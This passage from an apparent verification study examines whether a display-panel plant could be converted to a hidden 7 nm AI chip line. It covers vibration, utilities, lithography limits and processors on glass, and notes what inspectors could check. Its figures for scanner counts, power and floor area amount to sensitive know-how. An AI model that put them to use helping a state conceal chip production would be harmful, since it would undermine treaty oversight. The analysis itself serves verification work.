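Larger glass may also have led display makers to build stiffer floors. Display lithography machines have grown with the glass, and their moving parts shake the floor. Baek, Chun and Park (2011), in *A Study on How to Predict and Evaluate the Dynamic Stiffness Criteria*, calculated how far a floor can be allowed to move per unit of force as the machines grow with each glass generation. Some Gen 8.5 and Gen 10.5 plants may therefore have lithography bays with less vibration than VC-C allows, but only on-site measurements could settle this.

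### What a new foundation can and cannot repair

Cleanrooms usually have a raised floor of removable panels, which is too flimsy for heavy precision tools. The tools stand instead on pedestals, solid blocks that rest on the structural beams beneath. A good pedestal keeps the tool clear of the raised floor, spreads its weight and adds mass, but it can't be steadier than the beams that hold it up.

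*An analysis and assessment of transient vibration phenomenon for precision equipment* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2007) describes a case where a sound pedestal wasn't enough to prevent a vibration problem. A 33-tonne machine in an LCD plant was leaving faint stains on the glass about every 5 mm. Its nozzle head travelled at 150 mm per second, so the spacing suggested a vibration of around 30 Hz. The team put sensors on the head, the stone table below it, the pedestal and the beams.

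The main fault was traced to a robot that loaded sheets of glass from a rack into the machine. When the robot ran at full speed, the pedestal shook at 26 Hz with an acceleration of 4.8 mm/s², well within the manufacturer's limit. The vibration was 17 times stronger at the nozzle head, because the head's structure resonated near that frequency. Slowing the robot to 80% while it carried glass cut the head's motion to about a quarter. A vacuum pump on the floor below caused a weaker vibration at 83 Hz.

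The same vibration would be a much bigger problem under a wafer scanner. An acceleration of 4.8 mm/s² at 26 Hz corresponds to a velocity of 20 to 30 µm/s, depending on whether the figure is an average or a peak. That is roughly twice the VC-C limit and at least six times the VC-E limit. The nozzle machine's limit was so loose that nobody had a reason to reduce the vibration there, and the floor under the plant's lithography machines may have been better. Still, one glass-handling robot can evidently shake the floor near it far more than advanced lithography allows.

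This is a serious problem for a partitioned plant, where such robots run day and night. It matters less in a refitted plant, where the owner has removed them. In both, the wafer line adds many vacuum pumps.

Baek and colleagues report that a pedestal tied rigidly to the beams can be as stiff as the beams, but if a tool needs more stiffness than that, the beams themselves need work. They add that the extra steel under the pedestal is hard to fit, the block is heavy, casting it in place makes dust, and moving it later is difficult. The dust would threaten any panel production still going on nearby.

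Sideways motion is harder still to fix from inside the building. Brownjohn describes a memory-chip maker whose new electron microscopes produced images that wobbled by one or two micrometres. The microscopes stood one floor above the ground in a purpose-built factory that was swaying. A pedestal can't help when the whole building moves together. Gaps between parts of a building may also work poorly below 10 Hz, a range that includes slow sway and some of the vibration from passing trucks. Active isolators under a tool can cancel part of the motion, but slow movements are the hardest to cancel.

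Most of the wafer line doesn't need such a floor. ASHRAE notes that fab designers have always kept the lithography area separate, partly so that they could build the rest more cheaply. In a converted display plant, most deposition, etching and cleaning tools could stand on the existing floor, but the lithography and measuring tools would need strengthened beams, and perhaps extra columns, beneath them. A state that builds a new plant can specify VC-E for that area from the start.

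### Height, weight and the level below

Display plants have plenty of height. ASHRAE groups them with high-bay cleanrooms, whose ceilings start at about 12 metres, and places them among the lower ones. Rooms in a multi-storey plant may be lower than that.

A display plant's ceiling may not be strong enough to carry wafers, though. Chip fab designers build the ceiling to hold the rails that carry wafer boxes, along with filters, lights and maintenance workers. In the display plants that O'Halloran and colleagues describe, the glass travels in cassettes about the size of an office desk, on conveyors and rail vehicles supported by the floor. A wafer line in such a plant would need new steelwork to hold overhead rails.

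A line that starts 5,000 wafers a month might not need overhead vehicles, because it starts only about seven boxes a day. If each wafer goes through 1,000 steps and every step needs a move, the line makes about 280 box moves an hour. That is a lot to carry by hand, but vehicles on the floor could probably manage it.

Most wafer tools are unlikely to be too heavy for a display plant's floor. The nozzle machine that Baek and colleagues studied weighed about two tonnes per square metre of its footprint. O'Halloran and colleagues describe individual display tools 20 to 40 metres long and 7 to 10 metres wide. Wafer tools are much smaller, although the heaviest scanners would need a structural check.

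A wafer line also needs a sub-fab for its pumps, power supplies and exhaust treatment. Display plants often have a similar level, and BOE planned to use one for its microdisplay line. But the existing pipes and ducts run to where the display tools used to be, and there are too few of them for a wafer line. ASHRAE counts more than 50 separate utilities in a typical wafer fab, and O'Halloran and colleagues say that display plants use much less of each service per square metre than chip fabs do. A site with ample total supplies can therefore still deliver too little to the hall where the wafer tools stand.

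### Power, outside air, water and gases

A display plant should have enough electricity for an advanced chip fab. The Hsinchu plant that Chang and colleagues studied has a cleanroom of 59,760 m² and makes small Gen 3.5 panels. They report that 688,801 kilowatt-hours is 0.32% of its yearly consumption, so the plant uses about 215 million kilowatt-hours a year, or 25 megawatts on average. That is about 0.4 kilowatts per square metre of cleanroom.

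A hidden line with 15,000 m² of cleanroom would draw about 6 megawatts at the Hsinchu plant's rate per square metre, or 18 megawatts at three times that rate. As a cross-check, 5,000 wafers a month at a rough allowance of 2,000 kilowatt-hours each would need 14 megawatts. Even the small Hsinchu plant could supply that if it stopped making panels. The largest display cleanrooms exceed 186,000 m², according to ASHRAE, and a plant that size would use about 76 megawatts at the Hsinchu rate. A wafer line drawing 14 to 18 megawatts would add roughly a fifth to a quarter to that load, which a site with some spare capacity could supply.

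Outside air could be a tighter constraint than electricity. Wafer tools give off acids, solvents and toxic gases, so a fab has to constantly blow air out and replace it with outside air. ASHRAE's common rates for this replacement air come to 55 to 110 m³ an hour per square metre of cleanroom, or 0.55 to 1.65 million m³ an hour for 10,000 to 15,000 m². O'Halloran and colleagues estimate that a complete Gen 5 display plant needs up to about 1.7 million m³ an hour.

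A wafer line on a small part of the floor might therefore need between a third and nearly all of an older display plant's air supply. A closed plant has that capacity to spare, although some of its ducts and scrubbers, which wash fumes out of the exhaust, may be designed for different chemicals. A working plant would need new air handlers, ducts and scrubbers.

The purity of the water supply is a bigger concern than its quantity. A line making 5,000 wafers a month would process about 1/400 of the area that BOE's Gen 6 plant in Beijing can process in glass. Even if wafers needed 100 times as much water per unit of area as glass, the line would use only about a quarter as much water as that plant.

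Fabs rinse wafers with ultrapure water, and IEEE puts the smallest particle that can ruin an advanced chip at about 3 nm. The best online counters detect particles down to 20 nm, and they miss at least 95% of particles that size. Fabs therefore can't test whether their water is clean enough, so they have to choose filters, pipes and valves that shed as little contamination as possible. Adding a better final filter to a display plant's old pipework is unlikely to be enough, because IEEE's experts worry that some contaminants pass through the final filters and form particles when the water dries on the wafer.

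A 7 nm line without EUV machines also needs pure water for its scanners, which print through a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. IEEE sets a limit of one part per billion for organic carbon in that water. The display plant's existing system could provide the feed water, but the wafer line would need its own final treatment and pipes.

Display plants and chip fabs use many of the same main types of gas, but O'Halloran and colleagues say that display plants accept lower purity and more particles. Purifiers near the tools can remove much of that difference. The chip line would also need extra gas cabinets, leak detectors and pipes for any gases the display process didn't use.

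### What an EUV scanner asks of a building

A state that wants to go well beyond 7 nm will want EUV lithography, which makes heavier demands on the building. *Power is next challenge for EUV lithography* (Flaherty, 2024) reports that EUV machines need much more room than older ones, especially height, so chipmakers tend to put them in new buildings. High-NA machines, the newest type, draw up to 1.4 megawatts each. In fabs that have them, EUV machines use about 11% of the electricity.

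A low ceiling doesn't rule out every older building. In a forum discussion of Flaherty's article, one commenter says that Intel raised the ceiling of an Oregon fab to fit overhead transport for 300 mm wafers, and expects that a similar renovation for EUV would cost less than a new shell. The commenter cites no source. A display hall with a 12-metre ceiling might not need that work.

The sub-fab, the level below the cleanroom, could be harder to adapt. An EUV machine prints in a vacuum containing a little hydrogen, so it needs large pumps and equipment to make the hydrogen exhaust safe. Edwards, a British maker of vacuum pumps, says that this supporting equipment may take up significantly more floor area than the machine above it, which can limit how many machines a fab can hold. Edwards also sells a combined pump and exhaust unit less than 2 metres high, so headroom need not be a problem.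 Jos Donders, a manager at Edwards, told Semiconductor Digest's *EUV* that the machines are meant to run continuously, so the pumps and exhaust treatment must be very reliable.

An EUV scanner needs a strengthened floor, and its supporting equipment would have to stand close by. The deeper beams and extra columns that strengthen the floor would take up room on the lower level, where the pumps also have to fit. In an existing display plant, this would probably mean rebuilding the lithography bay on both levels. A hidden 7 nm line that did not use EUV could avoid this work, which is the most demanding part of the conversion.

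### Cost and overall fit

The cost of the building work is unlikely to stop a state. BOE's estimate for its microdisplay conversion is about $1,240 per square metre. At that rate, converting 15,000 m² would cost less than $20 million. Converting a building for advanced logic would cost far more, particularly for the floor and pipework, but even at ten times BOE's rate the total would be under $200 million. ASHRAE puts the cost of a complete new fab, though a much larger one, at $10 billion to $15 billion.

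The table rates each item "ready" if the wafer line could use what is there, "adaptable" if it would need new equipment inside the existing structure, and "reconstruction" if the structure itself would have to change. A plant designed for wafers from the start would need none of this work.

| Item | Display plant | Advanced wafer line | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles in room air | ISO 6 in general production | ISO 6 in the room, ISO 1 at the wafer | Ready; ISO 7 areas need more fans and filters |
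| Airborne chemicals | Looser limits, much ammonia | Parts per trillion | Adaptable; harder beside a working panel line |
| Temperature and humidity | ±1 °C, 55 ± 5% | ±0.3 °C at lithography, 35–50% ± 2–3 points | Adaptable |
| Floor under lithography tools | VC-C | VC-D to VC-E | Reconstruction, unless the floor measures better than its design |
| Floor under most other tools | Built for very large machines | Less strict than lithography | Ready |
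| Ceiling height | Often about 12 m | Room for tools and overhead rails | Ready in most halls |
| Wafer transport | Conveyors and vehicles on the floor | Rails under the ceiling | Adaptable |
| Level below the cleanroom | Often present, with display pipework | More than 50 utilities | Adaptable |
| Electricity | About 25 MW in a small plant | Roughly 14–18 MW | Ready in total; new local wiring |
| Outside air and exhaust | Up to 1.7 million m³ an hour (Gen 5) | 0.55–1.65 million m³ an hour | Adaptable if closed; new plant needed if working |
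| Ultrapure water | Enough water, lower purity | Free of particles down to a few nm | Adaptable, with new final treatment and pipes |
| Process gases | Similar types, lower purity | Higher purity and more types | Adaptable |
| EUV scanner bay | No equivalent | Height, stiff floor, large pump area, hydrogen | Reconstruction |

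## Lithography on glass and on wafers

The floor of a converted display plant could be steady enough for a wafer line, but the plant's lithography machines could not print an advanced chip. The basic design of their optics prevents them from printing lines much finer than a micrometre. A hidden line would therefore have to bring in lithography machines built for wafers.

### How a display scanner works

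Most lithography machines for displays and advanced chips are scanners. A scanner lights a narrow strip of the mask at a time and moves the mask and the glass or wafer together, building up the image much as a photocopier does. Resolution is the narrowest line and space that a scanner prints reliably, and overlay is how closely one printed layer lines up with the layer beneath.

Display scanners project the mask at 1:1, so the pattern on the glass is the same size as the pattern on the mask. Other ratios are impractical because panels are so large. A 65-inch television panel is about 1.4 metres wide, so a mask four times larger, as in chipmaking, would be nearly 6 metres wide.

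The optics still have to cover a wide strip of glass. *Supporting larger glass plates with the multi-lens system* describes how Nikon does this with two rows of lenses that act as a single giant lens. Nikon's largest model has 14 lenses. Canon, the other big Japanese maker, uses mirrors instead. Its *FPD Lithography Equipment* describes machines in which light reflects five times between mask and glass, and the main mirror is about 1.5 metres across.

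The light is ultraviolet, usually from mercury lamps, which shine most strongly at a few wavelengths. The most useful is the i-line at 365 nm. Mirrors reflect every wavelength at the same angle, so Canon can use everything from the i-line to the g-line at 436 nm at once, which makes the exposure brighter and faster. For finer patterns it uses shorter wavelengths, from 290 to 380 nm.

Layers are also hard to align on large glass. Display glass expands by about three parts per million per degree, so a sheet 2.62 metres long grows by about 0.8 µm when it warms by a tenth of a degree. Canon encloses its scanners in chambers that hold the temperature to within a tenth of a degree. Heat treatment between layers distorts the glass further, so the scanner measures marks on each sheet and stretches or shrinks the image to fit.

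### How a wafer scanner differs

A wafer scanner prints the mask's pattern at one quarter scale, which makes fine masks easier to produce and shrinks any errors in them. Nikon lists an exposure area of 26 by 33 mm for one of its wafer scanners. The scanner prints one field of that size, moves the wafer and repeats. Its standard speed rating is based on 96 exposures per wafer. A large AI chip nearly fills one field.

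Wafer scanners also use shorter wavelengths. The older deep-ultraviolet machines use lasers at 248 or 193 nm. The most capable of these, called immersion scanners, print at 193 nm through water. EUV machines use light at 13.5 nm, which lenses would absorb, so they use only mirrors.

The table compares six machines. The display figures come from Nikon and Canon's *MPAsp-E903T*. The immersion scanner's resolution comes from Environmental Expert's catalogue page *ASML Veldhoven*, and its overlay comes from Raaijmakers (2021). The EUV figures come from Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* and van Gerven's *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools*.

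| Scanner | Prints on | Light | Resolution | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikon FX-103SH | Gen 10.5 glass | 365–436 nm | 2.2 µm | ±500 nm |
| Nikon FX-88SL | Gen 8.6 glass | About 365 nm | 1.5 µm | ±300 nm |
| Canon MPAsp-E903T | Gen 6 glass | Broadband deep ultraviolet | 1.2 µm | ±250 nm |
| Nikon FX-6AS | Gen 6 glass | 365 nm | 1.0 µm, with a special mask | ±230 nm |
| ASML NXT:2050i (immersion) | 300 mm wafers | 193 nm | 38 nm | 1 nm |
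| ASML NXE:3800E (EUV) | 300 mm wafers | 13.5 nm | 13 nm | 0.9 nm |

The FX-88SL's finest line is about 115 times as wide as the NXE:3800E's, so the EUV machine could print about 13,000 of its smallest features in the area of one of the FX-88SL's. Compared with the immersion scanner, the FX-88SL's finest line is about 40 times as wide and its smallest feature takes up about 1,600 times the area.

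The overlay gap is even wider, at about 300 times for either wafer machine. The ratio is approximate because the makers may measure overlay slightly differently.

Display scanners are good at covering large areas quickly. The FX-103SH exposes a Gen 10.5 sheet in a minute, or nearly 600 m² of glass an hour, while the immersion scanner processes 295 wafers an hour, or about 21 m².

### Why adjustment can't close the gap

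The resolution of any of these machines follows from a formula that ASML calls the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k1 × λ ÷ NA

CD is the width of the smallest feature, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the angle of the light, the design of the mask and the chemistry of the resist. Engineers can reduce k1 with better techniques, but it cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure.

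If the FX-88SL works at a k1 of 0.5, it would need a numerical aperture of about 0.12 to print 1.5 µm lines with 365 nm light. The table shows the finest lines the machine could print with perfect technique, first with its existing optics and then with replacement optics.

| Optics | λ (nm) | NA | Smallest line at k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display scanner as built | 365 | 0.12 | 760 nm |
| Perfect lens in air, same light | 365 | 1.0 | 91 nm |
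| Immersion scanner | 193 | 1.35 | 36 nm |
| EUV scanner | 13.5 | 0.33 | 10 nm |

Perfecting the technique would only halve the line width. Even with an ideal lens as well, the lines would be more than twice as wide as an immersion scanner's. Depth of focus, the range of heights over which the image stays sharp, shrinks with the square of the numerical aperture. It is roughly 25 µm at an aperture of 0.12 but less than half a micrometre at 0.9, and a large sheet of glass isn't flat enough for such a lens to print on it. The lens would also cover only a small field. Changing the light, the lens, the field and the stage would amount to building a wafer scanner.

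Chipmakers have run into the limit on k1. *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography System for Volume Production* (2007) gives a resolution of 36.5 nm for the first scanner with a numerical aperture of 1.35, about 2% above the theoretical minimum. Since then, chipmakers have made finer patterns without EUV by splitting one layer among several exposures, and a display maker might hope to do the same.

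One way to split a layer is to print every second line with one mask and the lines between them with another. The second set has to land accurately in the gaps. If the lines are 38 nm wide, a 300 nm error puts the second set nearly four line-and-space pairs out of place. Smaller errors matter too because, as Bart Paarhuis of ASML told Raaijmakers, misaligned features touch over a smaller area, which raises the resistance and makes the chip slower and use more power.

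The other main method needs no second exposure to multiply the lines, so it is more promising for a display maker. The fab prints a set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the originals, leaving two narrow lines in place of each one. Doing this twice gives four. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, inferred that SMIC starts with lines 128 nm apart and ends with silicon ridges about 32 nm apart, which form the bodies of its transistors.

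The FX-88SL's lines repeat every 3,000 nm. Reducing that spacing to 32 nm would take six or seven rounds of line doubling instead of two, and each round carries over the unevenness of the one before. The fab would then have to cut the lines into separate transistors and wire them together, using further masks aligned to the lines. With an overlay error of 300 nm, a cut would land about nine lines away from its target.

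Better calibration won't make a display scanner accurate enough for advanced chips. According to Raaijmakers, ASML took from 2010 to 2021 to reduce the overlay error of its immersion scanners from 3 nm to 1 nm. The last step alone involved changes to the lens, the wafer stage, the water system and the software. A display scanner would need an improvement a hundred times as large as the one ASML made over that whole period.

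### Making 7 nm chips without EUV

The wafer scanners in a hidden line need not be EUV machines. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips without them, and TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* notes that Intel has also made 7 nm products with immersion scanners alone, though this takes longer and probably lowers yields.

SMIC has pushed the method further. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that the processor in a new Huawei phone was made with a third-generation 7 nm process that uses no EUV. Ahmad and Wagner took the same chip apart and found metal lines only 32.5 nm apart, centre to centre. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* reports an estimated density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly above the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, which uses EUV for some layers.

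Achieving this density makes SMIC's manufacturing more complex and expensive. Tom's Hardware reports that a 7 nm chip can need up to 34 patterning steps without EUV and nine with it. The finished chips are also inefficient. Ahmad and Wagner found that the fastest core in Huawei's processor draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more work on one watt. Part of that difference comes from the design of Huawei's chip and from Apple's use of newer processes, so the comparison overstates how much efficiency is lost by working without EUV.

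A phone processor is also easier to make than an AI chip. Huawei's is about 140 mm², and a large AI die is about six times that size. If 80% of the phone chips were free of defects, only about 26% of the larger dies would be (0.8⁶). Designers can make many of the defective dies usable by switching off faulty sections. The 20% yield used as the poor case for floor area is therefore realistic for an inexperienced line, and perhaps a bit pessimistic.

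A line of 5,000 wafers a month would need perhaps two to four immersion scanners, along with some older machines. If each of the 34 patterning steps takes one exposure, the line makes 170,000 of these exposures a month. One NXT:2050i could make about 215,000 a month at its rated 295 wafers an hour, but real machines run well below their rated speed. Some of the coarser layers would also need immersion scanners, and the older machines would handle the rest. The low-yield version, at 12,500 wafers a month, would need perhaps five to ten immersion scanners.

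ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners and 48 EUV machines in 2025, a small enough number to track. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that Chinese customers bought 70% of the immersion machines sold in 2024. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China. The Netherlands has required export licences for ASML's more advanced immersion scanners since late 2023 and extended the rule to older models in 2024, but ASML had already delivered many by then. A treaty body would have to locate those machines as well as track new sales.

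A state might also try to avoid ASML altogether by buying Canon's nanoimprint machine, which stamps the pattern into the resist instead of projecting it and sells for roughly $15 million to $20 million. It can make lines 14 nm wide, but its overlay error is 2.4 to 3.2 nm, and a single particle between stamp and wafer can ruin a die. No major chipmaker has committed to using it to make logic chips in volume, so it looks like a poor choice for a secret production line whose operators can't easily ask for help. Verifiers should still include it in any list of controlled machines.

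EUV is therefore a poor test for a hidden line. An EUV machine in a display plant would be strong evidence of a hidden chip line, but its absence would prove little. Inspectors would do better to look for any lithography machine that takes 300 mm wafers and ask what it makes. They could hardly mistake one for a display scanner such as Canon's Gen 6 model, which is 8 metres wide, 11 metres deep and over 6 metres high, and takes sheets of glass larger than a door. Inspectors could also check the number of display scanners against export records, because Nikon states that its models need government authorisation to leave Japan.

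### What a display line could compute with by itself

Display transistors can perform logic as well as switch pixels, so a state might in principle build processors on glass instead of wafers. Researchers have built several working processors from thin-film transistors, mostly for cheap, flexible products such as smart labels and health patches.

The British firm Pragmatic made two of the best-known flexible processors. It worked with the chip designer Arm on the first, PlasticARM, in 2021. eeNews Europe's *Arm shows first plastic M0 microcontroller* reports that the processor has 18,334 gates, the small groups of transistors that each perform one logical operation. *Flexible Processors?* (Hertz, 2021) puts its top clock rate at 29 kHz, or 29,000 cycles a second. *Bendable non-silicon RISC-V microprocessor* (Ozer, Kufel and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor, Flex-RV, which runs at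 60 kHz and includes a small accelerator for machine learning.

Both chips make display plants look more capable than they are, because Pragmatic makes them on round 200 mm substrates at 0.6 to 0.8 µm, finer than any display scanner in the table can print. Çeliker, Dehaene and Myny (2024) report a more direct test in *Multi-project wafers for flexible thin-film electronics by independent foundries*. They had the 6502, the 1975 processor used in the Apple II, made in polysilicon on Gen 3.5 display plates and in an oxide semiconductor at Pragmatic. The oxide version's transistors are a quarter as long and packed four times as densely, but the polysilicon version runs over six times as fast.

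The newest design is FLEXI, a family of polysilicon AI chips from Tsinghua University, Peking University and other institutions. TrendForce's *Flexible AI Chip Integrating 10,628 Transistors Debuts* (2026) describes the smallest member, FLEXI-1. CGTN (2026) reports that the chips run at up to 12.5 MHz and that one identified its wearer's activity with 97.4% accuracy from heart rate, breathing, temperature and skin moisture.

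| Processor | Made on | Size of circuit | Area (mm²) | Top clock rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlasticARM (2021) | 200 mm round substrate | 18,334 gates | 59.2 | 29 kHz | 21 mW |
| 6502 in oxide | 200 mm round substrate | 16,392 transistors | 25 | 71 kHz | 135 mW |
| 6502 in polysilicon (2024) | Gen 3.5 display plate | 12,628 transistors | 75 | 455 kHz | 15 mW |
| Flex-RV (2024) | 200 mm round substrate | 12,596 gates | 17.5 | 60 kHz | 5.8 mW |
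| FLEXI-1 (2026) | Flexible plastic | 10,628 transistors | 31.1 | 12.5 MHz (best of family) | 0.056 mW at its lowest |

Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion transistors on a die of 814 mm². Çeliker and colleagues report 161 transistors per square millimetre for the processor on display plates. At that density, the same number of transistors would cover:

80,000,000,000 ÷ 161 ≈ 497,000,000 mm², or 497 m²

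This is about 50 sheets of Gen 10.5 glass for one chip. Other densities give smaller answers, though none that would make a usable chip:

| Basis | Transistors per mm² | Area for 80 billion (m²) | Gen 10.5 sheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6502 on display plates | 161 | 497 | 50 |
| FLEXI-1 | 342 | 234 | 24 |
| 6502 in oxide | 662 | 121 | 12 |
| 6502 on display plates, shrunk from 3 µm to 1 µm | 1,450 | 55 | 6 |
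| SMIC's third 7 nm process | 113,400,000 | 0.0007 | – |

The shrunken 6502 is hypothetical. We derived it by assuming that density rises with the square of the reduction in size, and by using the finest resolution in Nikon's range, which Nikon offers only for Gen 6 glass. Çeliker and colleagues doubt that polysilicon transistors are worth shrinking much below a micrometre, because the material's many small crystals make tiny transistors slower and less uniform.

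A display company has plenty of glass, so the area needed might not by itself stop a determined state. BOE's Hefei line could start 50 sheets in about 18 minutes. Some transistors would fail, but the builder could divide the circuit into small blocks and bypass the faulty blocks. In the display-plate version of the 6502, 89% of the processors worked.

Speed is a bigger obstacle. The H100 runs at about 1.8 GHz, roughly 4,000 times the clock rate of the display-built 6502. Matching one H100 would therefore take 4,000 of these 497 m² circuits, covering about 2 square kilometres, even if they could share the work perfectly.

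Power is a worse problem. Eighty billion transistors would make about 6.3 million copies of the 6502, which would draw 97 kilowatts at 15.3 milliwatts each. Matching one H100 would take 4,000 such circuits, which would draw nearly 400 megawatts, compared with the H100's 0.7 kilowatts. Oxide circuits also draw current when idle, because the usual oxides give only one of the two complementary types of transistor that efficient logic needs. Ozer and colleagues found that this idle current accounts for 99% of Flex-RV's power.

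FLEXI gives the strongest case for glass. If a display maker could match FLEXI-1's density and the family's top clock rate everywhere, the H100 would be only 144 times as fast, and about 34,000 m² of circuits, or 3,400 Gen 10.5 sheets, could replace it. If the Hefei line stopped making panels, its monthly output of 120,000 sheets could replace 35 H100s. That is more than double the 16 that the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would let anyone hold outside declared facilities.

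Running the chips would take far too much power, though. CGTN gives a power draw of 2.52 milliwatts at the top clock rate. If a chip the size of FLEXI-1 draws that much, one month's output would need about 95 megawatts, more than the 76 megawatts estimated for the largest display cleanrooms. It would do the work of 35 H100s, which together draw about 25 kilowatts. The hidden wafer line, at 5,000 wafers a month, would produce the equivalent of 50,000 H100s in the same month, if it could get memory and packaging.

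Memory would also be a problem on glass. According to Arm, PlasticARM has 128 bytes of working memory, and FLEXI-1 has the same amount (one kilobit). The H100 has tens of megabytes on the die and 80 gigabytes beside it. A state could buy ordinary memory chips for its glass processors, but it would have to connect them across hundreds of square metres. A square circuit of 497 m² is 22 metres on a side. A signal at half the speed of light takes about 150 nanoseconds to cross it, during which an H100 completes around 270 cycles.

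## Other tools and the staff: what carries over

Lithography accounts for only a few dozen of the 1,000 or more steps in making an advanced chip. The other steps deposit films, etch them, add dopants (atoms that change how silicon conducts), heat the wafer, clean it and measure the result. A display plant has machines for most of these jobs, but almost none of them could process advanced wafers, so a state would have to bring in much more than the scanners. The plant's staff would be more useful, provided that people who had already made advanced logic chips led them.

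### How glass limits temperature

Glass has no sharp melting point but gets gradually runnier as it warms, so glassmakers use three reference temperatures. At the strain point, stresses inside the glass relax over a few hours. At the annealing point they relax within minutes, and at the softening point the glass sags under its own weight. Corning's *EAGLE XG Glass PI Sheet* lists these temperatures as 669, 722 and 972 °C for a widely used display glass. Corning's *Lotus NXT Glass PI Sheet* gives 752, 806 and 1,043 °C for a glass meant for hotter processes.

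A logic fab's hottest steps reach 1,000 °C or more, at which the first glass would sag and the second would be close to sagging. Display makers have to keep the glass cooler still, below its strain point. If heat distorts a sheet 2.62 metres long by one part per million, features at its far end move by 2.6 µm, about nine times the overlay error of a good display scanner. The scanner can correct uniform shrinkage but not every local distortion.

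Display engineers have found ways to make decent transistors within these limits. The chip industry's standard process for depositing polysilicon was too hot for glass. *Flat-panel electronic displays* describes how researchers at GEC, a British company, made it work below 600 °C by cutting the chamber pressure from 26.6 pascals to less than 1.3.

Most polysilicon lines now melt amorphous silicon with an ultraviolet laser instead. The laser in *Performance Improvement of In-Ga-Zn Oxide Thin-Film Transistors by Excimer Laser Annealing* fires pulses of about 24 nanoseconds. In that time, heat travels only a few tenths of a micrometre into the half-millimetre-thick glass, so the silicon can melt while the glass stays cool.

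Laser annealing therefore gets round the temperature limit, but it doesn't produce the single crystal that a logic fab starts with. *A Review of the Progress of Thin-Film Transistors and Their Technologies* reports a mobility of 20 to 500 cm²/Vs for this kind of polysilicon. Mobility measures how readily charge moves, and pure crystalline silicon reaches about 1,400. Variation between transistors is a bigger problem than average mobility. The boundaries between crystals fall in different places in each transistor, so neighbouring transistors switch on at different voltages. A display maker can add circuitry to each pixel to compensate, but a processor with billions of transistors has no room for that.

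Oxide transistors need less heat. According to *Effects of Intense Pulsed Light (IPL) Rapid Annealing and Back-Channel Passivation*, manufacturers sputter the oxide in a vacuum and then heat it to more than 300 °C for about an hour. *Significant Performance and Stability Improvements of Low-Temperature IGZO TFTs* reports that display makers usually deposit the silicon dioxide insulator at 300 to 400 °C, and that hotter deposition makes it denser and less leaky. Chipmakers can grow much better silicon dioxide directly from the silicon crystal at 800 °C or more.

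Putting wafers instead of glass in a display machine would not lift these limits, because its manufacturer designed the heaters, seals and chamber walls for the temperatures that glass can withstand.

### Why the machines can't run advanced wafers

| Tool | Work on a display line | Main obstacle for advanced logic |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical vapour deposition | Forms silicon and insulating films from gases, usually with a plasma at 300–400 °C | Film thickness varies too much |
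| Sputtering | Knocks atoms off a solid target to coat the sheet with metal or oxide | Can't line trenches a few tens of nanometres wide |
| Wet etching | Dissolves unwanted metal in acid | Cuts sideways as well as down |
| Dry etching | Removes silicon and insulators with a plasma | Can't cut narrow features with upright walls |
| Ion doping | Fires dopants into polysilicon with a very wide beam | Dose, depth and angle vary too much |
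| Laser annealing | Melts a silicon film into small crystals | Logic needs one unbroken crystal |
| Cleaning | Washes moving sheets with brushes, jets and water | Leaves particles that would ruin a chip |
| Inspection | Finds faults of about a micrometre and tests pixels electrically | Can't see features tens of nanometres wide |
| Transport | Moves large sheets on conveyors and robots | Can't load wafers from sealed boxes |

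Most of these obstacles are problems of precision. The insulator in a display transistor may be 300 nm thick, so a 5% error is 15 nm, which makes little difference to a pixel. In a 7 nm chip, the whole insulating layer under the transistor's gate is 2 or 3 nm thick.

Wet etching has a similar problem. Acid that eats down through 300 nm of metal also eats roughly 300 nm sideways under each edge of the resist. A display maker can allow for that by printing a 2 µm line slightly too wide. The acid would remove a 30 nm line entirely.

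Many plants lack some of the machines in the table. Amorphous-silicon lines add dopants as a gas during deposition, so they don't need a separate doping machine. Laser annealers are expensive and hard to enlarge beyond Gen 6 glass, according to *The Mobility Enhancement of Indium Gallium Zinc Oxide Transistors via Low-temperature Crystallization*, so plants that make television panels rarely have them. The largest display plants, which have the most room for a wafer line, therefore tend to have the fewest of these machines.

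A carrier plate the size of a Gen 10.5 sheet could in principle hold 99 wafers inside a display machine. But at best this would work for a few thick protective films at the end of the process, where precision matters least. Old display chambers also contain traces of indium and other metals that could contaminate the wafers. A state that could obtain immersion scanners would gain very little from not having to buy ordinary deposition tools.

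### Logic steps with no display counterpart

An advanced fab also needs several kinds of machine that an ordinary panel line doesn't have. One is for atomic layer deposition, which builds the thin insulator under the gate. The machine lets in a gas that sticks to the surface in a single layer, flushes out the rest, lets in a second gas that reacts with the first layer, and flushes again. The resulting film is equally thick on the top and sides of the silicon ridges that form the transistors. Each cycle adds about 0.1 nm, so 2 nm of hafnium oxide takes around 20 cycles, but a 300 nm display film would take 3,000. Display companies have nevertheless developed versions of the technique for oxide transistors and for sealing OLED panels, so they might have a reason to own some machines of this kind.

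Epitaxy grows new crystal on existing crystal, continuing its atomic pattern. Logic fabs use it to add silicon-germanium or heavily doped silicon at the two ends of a transistor, which lowers resistance and can squeeze or stretch the silicon between them so that charge moves faster. Epitaxy can't work on glass, which has no crystal pattern to continue. Makers of micro-LED displays do use it, but to grow gallium nitride for the light source, in a different type of reactor.

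The third process is chemical-mechanical polishing, which fabs use to make fine copper wiring. Copper is hard to etch into narrow lines with a plasma, so fabs etch trenches into an insulator instead. They line the trenches with a thin barrier to stop copper from spreading into the chip, fill them with copper by electroplating, and polish the surface until copper remains only in the trenches. Display makers also use copper, but they coat the whole sheet with it and remove the excess with acid.

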